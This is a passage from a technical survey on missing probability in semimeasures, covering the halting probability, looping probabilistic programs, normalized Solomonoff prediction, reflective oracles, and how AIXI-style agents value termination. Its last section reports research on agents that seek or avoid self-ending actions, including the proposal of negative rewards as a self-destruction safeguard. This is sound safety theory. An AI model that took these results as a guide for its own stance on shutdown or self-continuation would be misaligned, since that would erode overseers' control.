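One objection is that something always stops a real computation eventually. The simulation and whatever stops it form a larger program that always halts, so a theory of real minds or machines doesn't need programs that might not. Icard replies that this objection would also rule out the original hare program, since nobody can run that without a limit either. People write unbounded loops to describe a procedure separately from the time and hardware available to run it, and that reason applies equally to programs that may never end.

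The reply works against someone who accepts the original program but rejects the version with the faster tortoise, though not against someone willing to give up unbounded loops altogether. That person would have to build a cap into every model and decide how to count runs that hit it, which is the problem of the missing probability again.

### The halting probability

A universal machine can run any program, supplied to it as a string of bits. Suppose that no valid program is the beginning of another, and feed the machine coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The probability that it halts is

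$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Gregory Chaitin introduced the number $\Omega$ in the 1970s. It is the total probability of all the machine's outputs, so $1 - \Omega$ is the probability lost to runs that never finish.

Anyone who knew the first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ could work out which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that had halted was at least the number given by those digits. Any program of up to $n$ bits still running would never halt, because if it did, it would add at least $2^{-n}$ to the total and push it above $\Omega$. No algorithm can decide which programs halt, so none can compute every digit of $\Omega$.

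Mathematicians can sometimes compute the first few digits of $\Omega$. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu determined the first 64 binary digits for one universal machine. In decimal the number begins 0.00787, so random input to that machine has a more than 99 per cent chance of producing no output. A machine that encodes its programs differently would have a different $\Omega$.

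Normalizing the outputs of such a machine means dividing by $\Omega$, and the estimates then lose their only guarantee, which was that each one is a lower bound. Suppose finished runs have so far contributed 0.2 to "1" and 0.1 to "0". The normalized estimate for "1" is 2/3. If more runs finish and "0" rises to 0.2, the estimate drops to 1/2, and if "1" then rises to 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.6. The estimates still converge, but they can move in either direction on the way.

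There also isn't always a program that can sample from the normalized distribution. If there were, the distribution would be lower semicomputable by the correspondence theorem. Since its probabilities add up to one, it would also be computable, and in general it isn't.

### Failed observations and endless loops

Programs that express statistical models usually contain observations, commands that discard runs contradicting the evidence. A run can therefore produce no result either because it fails an observation or because it never ends.

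Suppose a program sets $x$ to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. If $x$ is 0, an observation fails half the time, and if $x$ is 1, the program enters an endless loop half the time. Otherwise it returns $x$. Returning 0, returning 1, failing and looping each have probability 1/4.

| Runs to discard | Returns 0 | Returns 1 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Failed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
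| Failed and looping | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Klinkenberg, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions*, discard only the failed runs. They keep the failure probability in a separate term and divide everything else by one minus that term. A program that returns 1 half the time and fails otherwise then has probability 1 of returning 1. If it loops forever instead of failing, the probability stays at 1/2. Jansen and colleagues use the same rule, mainly so that a program with no observations keeps the meaning it had before observations were added to the language. Under that earlier meaning, a program that loops forever half the time has a total probability of 1/2.

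The probabilistic language R2 discards both runs that fail an observation and runs that never finish, as does the normalization in *A Type Theory for Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning*. Jansen and colleagues point out that an observation then becomes interchangeable with a loop that runs forever when the condition is false. This is harmless only if programs terminate almost surely apart from their observations.

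The rules are also undefined for different programs. As Jacobs (2016) emphasizes in *Hyper Normalisation and Conditioning for Discrete Probability Distributions*, normalization is undefined when the total is zero. A program that only loops therefore has no normalized distribution if looping runs count as discarded, but if only failed runs do, it has one that gives every output probability zero. Klinkenberg and colleagues describe a program for which their own rule is undefined. It flips a coin until it lands tails, but an observation inside the loop requires heads every time. Every run that would have ended fails, and the only run that never fails flips heads forever, which has probability zero, so the rule gives 0/0.

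Jacobs's remedy is to normalize but keep the totals. For the program that prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2, this gives a probability of 0.5 to the distribution "1 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.4" and a probability of 0.5 to "no output". The operation is always defined and loses no information.

A rejection sampler implements conditioning by restarting whenever a run fails and reporting the first result. Each run of the coin program has a 1/4 chance each of returning 0, returning 1, failing and hanging. Only failure leads to another attempt, so the sampler reports 0, reports 1 or hangs with probability 1/3 each. Jansen and colleagues prove that restarting failed runs always agrees with their rule. A sampler could report 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each only if it abandoned runs at a deadline, which would also discard slow runs that would have returned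 a result.

That gives the middle row of the table a clear practical meaning, but 1/3 isn't the right answer to every question. Suppose someone wants to know how the coin landed, given only that the run has not failed and never will. The probability that $x = 1$ is then 2/3, because all the looping runs have $x = 1$. Discarding the loops gives 1/2, which is correct for a run that has returned a result. It is badly wrong for someone who has waited an hour without output, because the lack of output is strong evidence that $x$ is 1.

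Some applications don't require normalizing for endless runs. *Elton* contains proofs about secure programs that interact with unknown, possibly hostile code. In one example, the hostile code can re-flip or reverse a hidden random bit but cannot read it. The bit stays fair, so the program returns each of "true" and "false" with probability at most 1/2. The hostile code may never return control, which would lower both probabilities, but the limits would still hold. Such limits suit security, where the danger is a wrong result, but a program that always hangs also satisfies them.

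### Bounds when a loop may not end

Exact answers are available for some programs with loops. In the method of Klinkenberg and colleagues, the user proposes an equivalent program without loops, and the method checks the equivalence automatically for a restricted class of programs. Finding such a program is often the hard part. *Weakest Preexpectation Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the theory to programs that draw from continuous distributions and may not end. The theory defines the answer for these programs but does not by itself provide a way to compute it.

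*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* offers a method that needs no help from the user. A computer follows each loop for a fixed number of rounds and records the probability $L(w)$ of having returned $w$, the probability $F$ of having failed, and the probability $R$ of still being inside a loop. The unfinished runs could go on to return $w$, fail, or do neither. After conditioning, the probability of $w$ therefore satisfies

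$$\frac{L(w)}{1-F} \;\le\; P(w) \;\le\; \frac{L(w)+R}{1-F-R}.$$

The paper's example is a puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel. Someone throws a die until it shows 6, and every throw happens to be even. The puzzle is to find how many throws it took. After the first few rounds, the probability of failure is 2/3, the probability of having finished in one throw is 1/6, and 1/9 is unresolved. The bounds on "one throw" are then 1/2 and 5/4, and the upper bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With more rounds, the unresolved probability shrinks towards zero and the bounds converge to the true value of 2/3.

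For the coin program, the bounds never get closer together. The probability of still being in the loop is 1/4 after ten rounds or ten million, so the bounds on "returns 1" stay at 1/3 and 1. The upper bound is looser than necessary because it counts the unfinished runs twice, once as returning 1 and once as failing. Since no run can do both, $(L(w)+R)/(1-F)$ is also a valid upper bound, which narrows the range to between 1/3 and 2/3. This range is the ignorance interval for the probability that remains after removing the failed runs.

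A second method in the same paper looks for a distribution that shrinks by at least a fixed factor on every pass through the loop. If one exists, the method gives tighter bounds and also limits quantities such as the average number of throws. It does not work for the coin program, because that program's endless loop keeps all of its probability on every pass.

A proof will narrow the range between 1/3 and 2/3, but more computing time will not. Anyone who reads the code and sees that the loop has no exit can move the 1/4 from "unfinished" to "never returns", and the probability of returning 1 is then exactly 1/3. The paper treats non-termination as usually a bug in a statistical model, which the person who wrote the model can look for. A learner that considers all programs cannot count on finding such a proof, because in any fixed system of axioms some endless loops cannot be proved endless.

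## Proofs about prediction: what renormalizing gains and costs

A learner that considers every program cannot sort out the endless ones, so it has to predict with them still in the mixture. Solomonoff's predictor does this. It starts from the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, writes an output that begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_p 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that make the machine print $x$ and have no shorter beginning that already does so. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes this as a union of two old maxims: keep every explanation that fits the data (Epicurus), and prefer the simple ones (Occam). Up to a constant factor, $M$ is also the universal mixture of semimeasures, with weight $2^{-k}$ for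 one that takes $k$ bits to describe.

The predictor gives the next symbol $a$ the probability $M(xa)/M(x)$. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the two predictions always add up to less than one, because programs that output nothing more after $x$ count towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$. It is easy to assign this missing probability to a symbol by mistake. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), for example, defines the prediction for 1 by this formula and the prediction for 0 as one minus that, which in effect gives all the missing probability to 0.

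### Dividing at every step

Solomonoff's own remedy was to rescale the predictions at each symbol:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

starting from a probability of one for the empty string.

A toy mixture contains three programs. Program A has weight 1/2, prints a single 1 and then loops forever without printing again. Program B has weight 1/4 and prints 1s forever. Program C has weight 1/4 and prints 0s forever. Every program prints a first symbol, so the probabilities for the first symbol sum to 1, and a 1 has probability 3/4. After a 1 appears, only A and B are still possible, and only B will print another. The unnormalized probability of a second 1 is therefore 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, and the missing 2/3 is the probability that no second symbol appears. Normalization raises the 1/3 to 1, because 1 is the only symbol that can come next.

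| | First symbol is 1 | Another 1 follows | 1s forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Normalized at every step | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Endless output only, normalized | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The normalized mixture gives "1s forever" a probability of 3/4, although B, the only program that prints this sequence, has a weight of 1/4. The rest comes from A, which prints the same first symbol as B and then prints nothing more. A reasoner who knew from the start that the output would never end would rule out A immediately and give B and C a probability of 1/2 each, as in the last row. For a program that prints one digit, normalizing is the same as conditioning on termination. On a stream, Solomonoff's version differs from conditioning on endless output because at each step it conditions only on one more symbol arriving.

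### When the source is computable

None of this matters in the long run if the data come from a computable probability measure $\mu$. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t}))^2\big]\le \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+O(1),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, the average is over data drawn from $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 100 bits long, the squared errors add up to at most about 35 on average, plus a constant that depends on the machine. Leaving the constant aside, the prediction is off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,500 steps on average, however long the sequence runs.

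The proof relies on $M(x)$ never falling below a fixed fraction of $\mu(x)$. Both predictions converge to the true probabilities, which add up to one, so the missing share goes to zero with probability one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that $M_{\text{norm}}(x)$ is never smaller than $M(x)$, so the normalized predictor keeps the guarantee.

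So normalizing also can't worsen a predictor's score if only the symbols that arrive are scored. Under the logarithmic score, each symbol gains $-\ln(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the missing share just before it. In the toy mixture, the second 1 gains about 1.1. But for a computable source the expected total gain is limited, because the plain predictor's total expected disadvantage against $\mu$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ (about 69 in the 100-bit case) plus a constant.

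### Learning a copied bit

Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable source for the whole sequence, which is a strong requirement in classification. Suppose a sequence alternates between images of handwritten characters and their correct labels. A fairly simple rule may connect each label to its image even if no simple rule generates the images. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) reduces the problem to a sequence such as 11 00 00 11 00 11, in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit copies the one before. A child would soon predict the even bits, but it had been an open question for six years whether Solomonoff's predictor would.

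Lattimore and colleagues prove that the probability $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives the copied bits converges to one, whatever the odd bits are. They also prove that this convergence can fail for unnormalized $M$, depending on the odd bits.

For the positive result, let $x$ be the sequence just before a copied bit, $b$ the correct next bit and $\bar b$ the wrong one. The normalized probability of the wrong bit is

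$$\frac{M(x\bar b)}{M(xb)+M(x\bar b)}.$$

Suppose a program's output begins with $x\bar b$. Everything in $x$ follows the pattern, so $\bar b$ is the first violation. If we add a checker that halts the program at its first violation, we get a program that prints exactly $x\bar b$ and halts. Up to a constant factor, $M(x\bar b)$ is therefore no larger than the probability that a random program prints $x\bar b$ and halts. Flipping the last bit takes only a short extra instruction, so this probability is about the same as that of printing $xb$ and halting. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shown that, along any infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the first $n$ bits and halt become negligible compared with those that print at least the first $n$ bits. So $M(x\bar b)$ becomes negligible compared with $M(xb)$.

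This argument also applies to the plain predictor's probability for the wrong bit, because that probability is never larger than the normalized one. If plain $M$ fails, it is because it leaves some probability unassigned to either bit, not because it gives the wrong bit a high probability.

Lattimore and colleagues make it fail by constructing strings after which $M$ gives almost no probability to any continuation. They choose a number $n$, start with an empty string $z$, and keep running the algorithm that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the estimate for $z0$ or $z1$ passes $2^{-n}$, they append the other bit to $z$. Each step excludes a branch with a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, and the total probability is at most 1, so the appending must stop. Neither $z0$ nor $z1$ then has a probability above $2^{-n}$.

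But $z$ is fairly probable, because the procedure is a program that needs only $n$ as input. It prints $z$ bit by bit and then waits forever for an estimate that never rises. Since $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits to encode, $M(z)$ is at least $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. With $n=30$, the two continuations together get less than two millionths of $M(z)$, times a constant. Joining suitable strings of this kind gives an infinite sequence on which the missing share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one. Doubling every bit of that sequence gives a new one in which each even bit copies the bit before it, and the missing share just before a copied bit repeatedly rises above some fixed level.

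This failure is easy to overstate. The sequence is built specifically to defeat $M$, and it can't be computable, because Solomonoff's theorem would then apply. Plain $M$ also keeps the probability of the correct bit above some positive constant while the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero. Someone who only had to guess the next bit would therefore eventually do equally well with either predictor. The difference would matter to someone who acts only at 99 per cent confidence, because plain $M$ could keep falling short of that on the copied bits.

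The theorem also assumes that the sequence is infinite. If $z$ really came from a program that prints it and then waits forever, $M$ would correctly assign nearly all the probability to silence, while the normalized predictor would wrongly assign probability 1 to another bit appearing.

### Patterns that abstain by never answering

The positive theorem applies to copying and to any other rule that takes the sequence so far and returns 0, 1 or an explicit "no prediction", provided it always halts, is right whenever it predicts, and predicts infinitely often. Lattimore and colleagues weaken the first condition slightly, requiring the rule to halt only on beginnings of the actual sequence.

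They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by never answering. One example uses a sequence with an entry for each program, 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A rule can run the next program and predict 1 if it halts. This rule is never wrong and makes infinitely many predictions, but it runs forever at every 0. The checker in the proof then gets stuck and can't look for violations further on. Nobody can rewrite the rule to return "no prediction" at the 0s, because that would solve the halting problem. The proof therefore requires rules to return an explicit "no prediction" when they abstain.

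Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the normalized predictor learns, and whether it also learns patterns that hold only with some probability. The second question matters for classification because labels are often noisy. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) studies the classification version of the problem, in which only errors on the labels count.

### The cost in computability

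Estimates of $M$ only rise towards the true value, whereas normalized estimates converge but can move up or down along the way. Values that an algorithm can approximate in this weaker sense are called limit computable. Some quantities are not even limit computable, and only a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any given program halts, could produce estimates that converge to them.

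Leike and Hutter place $M$, its normalized form and the mixture restricted to endless output on this scale. In words, their results are as follows:

| | Probability of a beginning | Probability of the next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | rising estimates | converging estimates |
| $M$, normalized at every step | converging estimates | converging estimates |
| Endless output only | falling estimates, given a halting oracle | converging estimates, given a halting oracle |
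| Endless output only, normalized | converging estimates, given a halting oracle | converging estimates, given a halting oracle |

Normalizing $M$ makes next-symbol predictions no harder to approximate on this scale, because the plain prediction $M(xa)/M(x)$ already divides one rising estimate by another, so its estimate can rise or fall. Neth's objection that normalization makes approximation harder holds for the probabilities of beginnings, but a predictor needs only the next symbol.

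The big jump is to the mixture restricted to endless output. It is defined by

$$\overline M(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{|y|=n}M(xy),$$

which keeps only the probability that survives through ever longer continuations. In the toy mixture this removes program A. In general, it requires knowing which programs print forever, so that for every $n$ they eventually print an $n$th symbol. Leike and Hutter show the difficulty with programs that first print an identifying string and then search for a solution to each of an endless list of problems, printing one more 0 whenever they find one. Such a program prints forever only if every problem on its list has a solution. Converging estimates of $\overline M$ would settle these questions in the limit, and for some families of lists no algorithm can do that. (They prove this for particular universal machines, and not for all of them.)

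Once $\overline M$ is available, normalizing it is trivial, because the same constant works for all strings. The 1/2 in the toy table is the right answer for someone who knows that the output never ends, but it comes from a method that no computer can approximate in general. A computer can approximate step-by-step normalization, which gives the 3/4. That is a good reason to use it, but not to regard its numbers as the correct conditional probabilities.

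### Oracles that fill the gap

A predictor that is more powerful than every program has trouble predicting other predictors as powerful as itself. $M$ is not computable, so a world that contains a second copy of $M$ is not among its hypotheses. Simulation doesn't help, because two predictors that simulate each other never finish. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this problem.

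A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. For each machine and input, the oracle's answers must follow a single threshold $q$ that is at least the probability of output 1 and at most one minus the probability of output 0. The oracle answers yes if $p<q$ and no if $p>q$, and it may answer at random if $p=q$.

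If the machine always halts, $q$ must be the true probability of output 1. For the looping program, $q$ can be any number in the ignorance interval from 0.3 to 0.8. The oracle fixes one number in that interval, and its answers to every machine are consistent with that number. A machine can find $q$ to any precision by querying the oracle about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This turns any semimeasure that such a machine generates into a probability measure, called its completion.

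The oracle must sometimes answer randomly because a machine can query it about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The machine outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. It always halts, so $q=1-a$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, giving $a=1$ and $q=0$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, giving $a=0$ and $q=1$. Only $a=1/2$ is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip.

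Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm tries larger and larger tables of rounded answers, runs the relevant machines for a limited number of steps, and rejects any table that their outputs contradict. It follows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. If they could, a machine could use one to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the machine itself and then do the opposite. Nothing in that calculation is random, so the contradiction would return. A $q$ of 0.6 also doesn't reveal whether the program hangs half the time or never. The oracle assigns the missing probability without detecting whether the program hangs, and so avoids the added computational difficulty of $\overline M$.

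It fills the gap arbitrarily, though. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, stress that the completion depends on the machine and not only on its output probabilities. Two versions of the looping program with the same output probabilities could have completions of 0.35 and 0.75. Meulemans and colleagues object that endless programs then add arbitrary amounts to a universal mixture, unrelated to how simple the programs are. They concede that this does little harm in computable worlds, where the mixture still converges to the truth.

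Their alternative is an oracle that answers questions about the predictions of the universal mixture itself, with the probability of endless runs left out. They prove that such an oracle exists, but it has two restrictions that reflective oracles don't have. Everyone who uses it must share the same prior, and a machine can consult it only a limited number of times per output bit, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

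The completions let reasoners include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues use them to construct limit-computable strategies for players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. In any computable game, the probability that each player plays close to a best response to the others approaches one. For this purpose, it matters more that all players complete the endless programs the same way than that they complete them correctly.

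### Predictors that have to run

None of these predictors can run on a real computer, and no predictor that can has the same guarantees. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes how to build a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor, by repeatedly running the predictor on the sequence so far and appending the bit it doesn't favour. The resulting sequence is computable, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns it, while the computable predictor never does better than a coin flip. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that if a prediction method has to be something one can carry out, no universal one exists.

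Approximation does not fully restore the guarantees either. As Neth points out, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The predictions of two approximations of one universal predictor can therefore differ forever on the same data.

The arithmetic of normalization carries over, since rescaling still raises the probability of whatever symbol arrives. But a real predictor has a deadline, and slow programs can miss it. In the toy mixture, suppose that program B takes longer than the deadline to print its second 1. After the first 1, no program has printed a next symbol in time, so normalizing means dividing zero by zero. Now add a fast program D, with a weight of 0.001, that prints a 1 followed by 0s. The plain prediction for 0 is about 0.1 per cent, but the normalized one is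 100 per cent, because D, the least credible program in the mixture, is the only one that has printed a next symbol.

Proofs in the limit don't cover this case, because B would always answer if it had unlimited time. A predictor with a deadline should therefore report the total along with the normalized prediction, as Jacobs proposed for programs. Here the total is 0.1 per cent, which is a clear reason not to rely on the normalized prediction of 100 per cent.

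## Proofs about agents: valuing the missing probability

A predictor can leave some probability unassigned and still be useful, but an agent must put a value on the possibility that nothing comes next, because it has to choose between actions. The standard setting for this problem is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions.

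At each step $t$, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. A policy picks the next action from the history so far. An environment gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{h_{1:t}}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}),$$

where $h_{1:t}$ ranges over histories of $t$ steps, $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ is the probability that the policy and environment together produce that history, and the discounts $\gamma_t$ shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It weights the possible environments by simplicity, as Solomonoff's predictor does with programs, and follows the policy with the highest value under the resulting mixture.

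This mixture is a semimeasure, like Solomonoff's, because some of its hypotheses describe histories that end. The value of a policy therefore depends on the value assigned to such an ending.

The formula for value implicitly handles the missing probability by weighting each reward by the probability that the history reaches it. If a history ends, the rewards already collected still count and every later step adds zero. Meulemans and colleagues describe another definition, under which an agent that dies after two steps gets no credit even for the rewards of those two steps. The two definitions agree whenever the probabilities add up to one.

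Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a small "perilous" environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$. An agent that always takes action 2 is still receiving rewards at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its policy is worth

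$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23.$$

An agent that knew this environment would therefore choose action 1. Under the alternative definition, always taking action 2 would have zero value, because the history is certain to end eventually.

### The loss as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies. Such an agent is only a rule that turns histories into actions. It needs a new percept before it can act again, so if none comes, it does nothing more.

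Martin and colleagues compare treating missing probability as death with a more familiar model, which adds a special percept to the environment. This percept has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears. Its probability at each step is the probability missing from the original environment at that step, so the new environment's probabilities add up to one. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments, since the extra terms in the sum are all zero. An agent can therefore behave as if death were worth 0 although its design includes nothing about death.

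Adding the same amount to every reward normally changes no decision, because all policies gain equally. This fails when probability is missing, because the agent collects the extra amount only while the history lasts. Suppose we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, so that action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is now worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3. The change lowers the value of the first policy by 3 and the second by only 1, because the history usually ends early under the second. The agent now prefers action 2, although the danger and the difference between the rewards are unchanged.

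Martin and colleagues prove the extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. An action that is certain to end the history has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The avoidance result covers only actions that are certain to be fatal. If action 2 in the original perilous environment gave a reward of 4, it would have a value of 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance at every step that the history ends.

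They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because they would give an agent a motive to destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a hazard and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to end.

Another difficulty is that the theorem is about percepts, and the end of percepts is a different event from the destruction of the agent's hardware. One of the agent's hypotheses might predict that after the hardware is destroyed, its camera shows black forever and every reward is −1. Another might predict that the percepts stop while the hardware is intact. Only the second outcome has value 0, and the mathematics doesn't tie it to the agent's destruction.

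### How survival changes the estimate

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience. Suppose it assigns 70 per cent probability to the perilous environment and 30 per cent to a safe twin, the normalized version of that environment, which gives the same rewards but never ends. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the safe twin, for an expected value of about 1.07, so the agent takes it.

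Each reward halves the odds of the perilous environment, because rewards there have only a 50 per cent chance of arriving. After five rewards, the probability of that environment has fallen from 70 to about 7 per cent. The agent then estimates a 3.4 per cent chance that its next action will end the history, although the chance is still 50 per cent if it is in the perilous environment.

Martin and colleagues prove the general version, assuming that the true environment is computable and that the agent uses AIXI's prior. A risky environment and its safe twin assign probabilities to the surviving percepts in the same proportions, but the twin assigns every surviving history at least as much probability as the risky environment does. Solomonoff's convergence theorem then applies to the twin, so AIXI's predictions converge to the twin's. AIXI's estimate of its chance of death therefore goes to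 zero along its actual history, whatever the true chance is.

In one sense this is sound reasoning. Given the 70–30 prior, about 93 per cent of the runs that reach a fifth reward are in the safe environment. But the agent can only observe evidence of safety. Surviving a risk lowers the weight of a risky environment relative to its twin, and the only event that would raise it is one that ends the agent. The theorem also describes only histories that continue, and in the perilous environment just one run in 32 reaches a fifth reward.

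If the agent starts out slightly more worried and gives the perilous environment 80 per cent, always taking action 2 is worth about 0.93. Action 1 pays 1 in both environments, so the agent's best plan is to take action 1 forever. Because that payoff is the same in both, the agent learns nothing about action 2, and the 80 per cent never changes. Martin and colleagues make the same point with an agent beside a cliff, which gets no evidence about whether jumping would kill it as long as it doesn't jump. Its estimate of the risk of death can go to zero for the actions it takes and stay high for the ones it avoids. The value of an ending therefore matters most early on, and for actions that the agent has not tried.

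### The loss as ignorance

For an agent that collects rewards, zero seems a natural value for an ending because the agent collects nothing afterward. Wyeth and Hutter also allow other goals, in which an agent has a utility for each endless history. For example, it might want its observations to be as surprising as possible. Such a utility function doesn't assign a value to a history that stops, so someone has to choose one.

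The utility function must be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, but never pressing the button gives none.

Wyeth and Hutter get the missing values from their credal set, which contains every way of dividing the lost probability among endless continuations. They then value a policy by the Choquet integral. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, this is

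$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least $b$. A history that stops after $x$ counts towards this probability only if every possible continuation of $x$ reaches $b$. The integral can also be written as

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p}\,\mathbf{E}_p[u]=\mathbf{E}_P[\underline u],$$

where $p$ ranges over the credal set. On the right, $P$ is an ordinary distribution over endless and stopped histories, which gives each stopped history its semimeasure loss. The function $\underline u$ equals $u$ on endless histories and gives each stopped history the utility of its worst continuation. So the agent acts as if the worst thing that could still happen follows every stop.

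This agrees with the standard value if all rewards come from a finite list of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation of a stopped history then gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does. An agent with such rewards makes the same choices under either interpretation.

The perilous environment is different because its possible rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter state that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is then higher than 2/3. The exact value follows from their definitions. At step $t$, the history is still running with probability $2^{-t}$ and pays 2. Otherwise it has stopped, and the worst continuation pays 1. The value is

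$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\big[2\cdot 2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big]=\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}+\sum_{t=1}^\infty 4^{-t}=1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43.$$

Action 1 is still worth 1, so the ranking reverses, and an agent that assumes the worst chooses the action that may end the history.

Two features of the calculation explain this odd result. First, the credal set does not restrict which rewards follow a stop, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 even though action 2 gives 2 for as long as the environment runs. Second, and more importantly, every member of the credal set is a distribution over endless histories, so some reward always arrives. The supposed worst case of 4/3 is therefore guaranteed only if rewards continue. If the history ends, the agent averages 2/3.

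### One number for the ending

Let $d$ be the reward per step that the agent assumes after a stop. Always taking action 2 is then worth $\tfrac23+\tfrac23 d$, which is more than action 1 whenever $d$ is above 1/2. The different treatments of the missing probability amount to different choices of $d$:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Reward per step after a stop | Value of action 2, against 1 for action 1 | With all rewards lowered by 3, against −2 for action 1 |
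|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | the lowest possible reward | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| Normalization | history never stops | 2 | −1 |

The last column shows that the preference under the ignorance reading doesn't depend on where the zero of the reward scale is set, which is an advantage over the death reading. When all rewards fall by 3, the lowest possible reward also falls by 3, so action 2 stays ahead by 1/3. Normalization has the same advantage, but it achieves this by ignoring the risk.

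The ignorance reading is instead sensitive to which rewards are listed as possible. Suppose a designer adds 0 to the list, although the environment never gives that reward while it runs. The worst continuation now gives 0, so the value of action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1.

So a designer who knows that a stop means destruction would do better to state this explicitly and choose $d$ directly. Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows this because it also covers utility functions that assign any value to each stopped history. This gives an ordinary expected utility with an explicit outcome for "no more percepts", and some of these utility functions can't be expressed as a worst continuation.

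### What the worst case gains in computability

The ignorance reading has one technical advantage over assigning arbitrary values to endings. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an algorithm can approximate both the semimeasure and the utility function from below, it can also approximate from below the Choquet value of a policy and the value of the best policy.

Suppose an algorithm is partway through simulating an environment. Some histories appear to have stopped, but a few of them will turn out to be slow. When a slow history produces another percept, the agent learns more about how it continues, and the worst outcome still possible either stays the same or improves. Each correction therefore never lowers the estimate.

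When death is valued at 0 and rewards are negative, corrections can lower the estimate. A history that seems to have stopped contributes 0 from that point on, so the estimate has to fall if the history then produces a reward of −1. The estimated probability of a stop can also move in either direction, because it is the difference between two rising estimates. An algorithm may still converge on the right value, but its estimates are no longer lower bounds.

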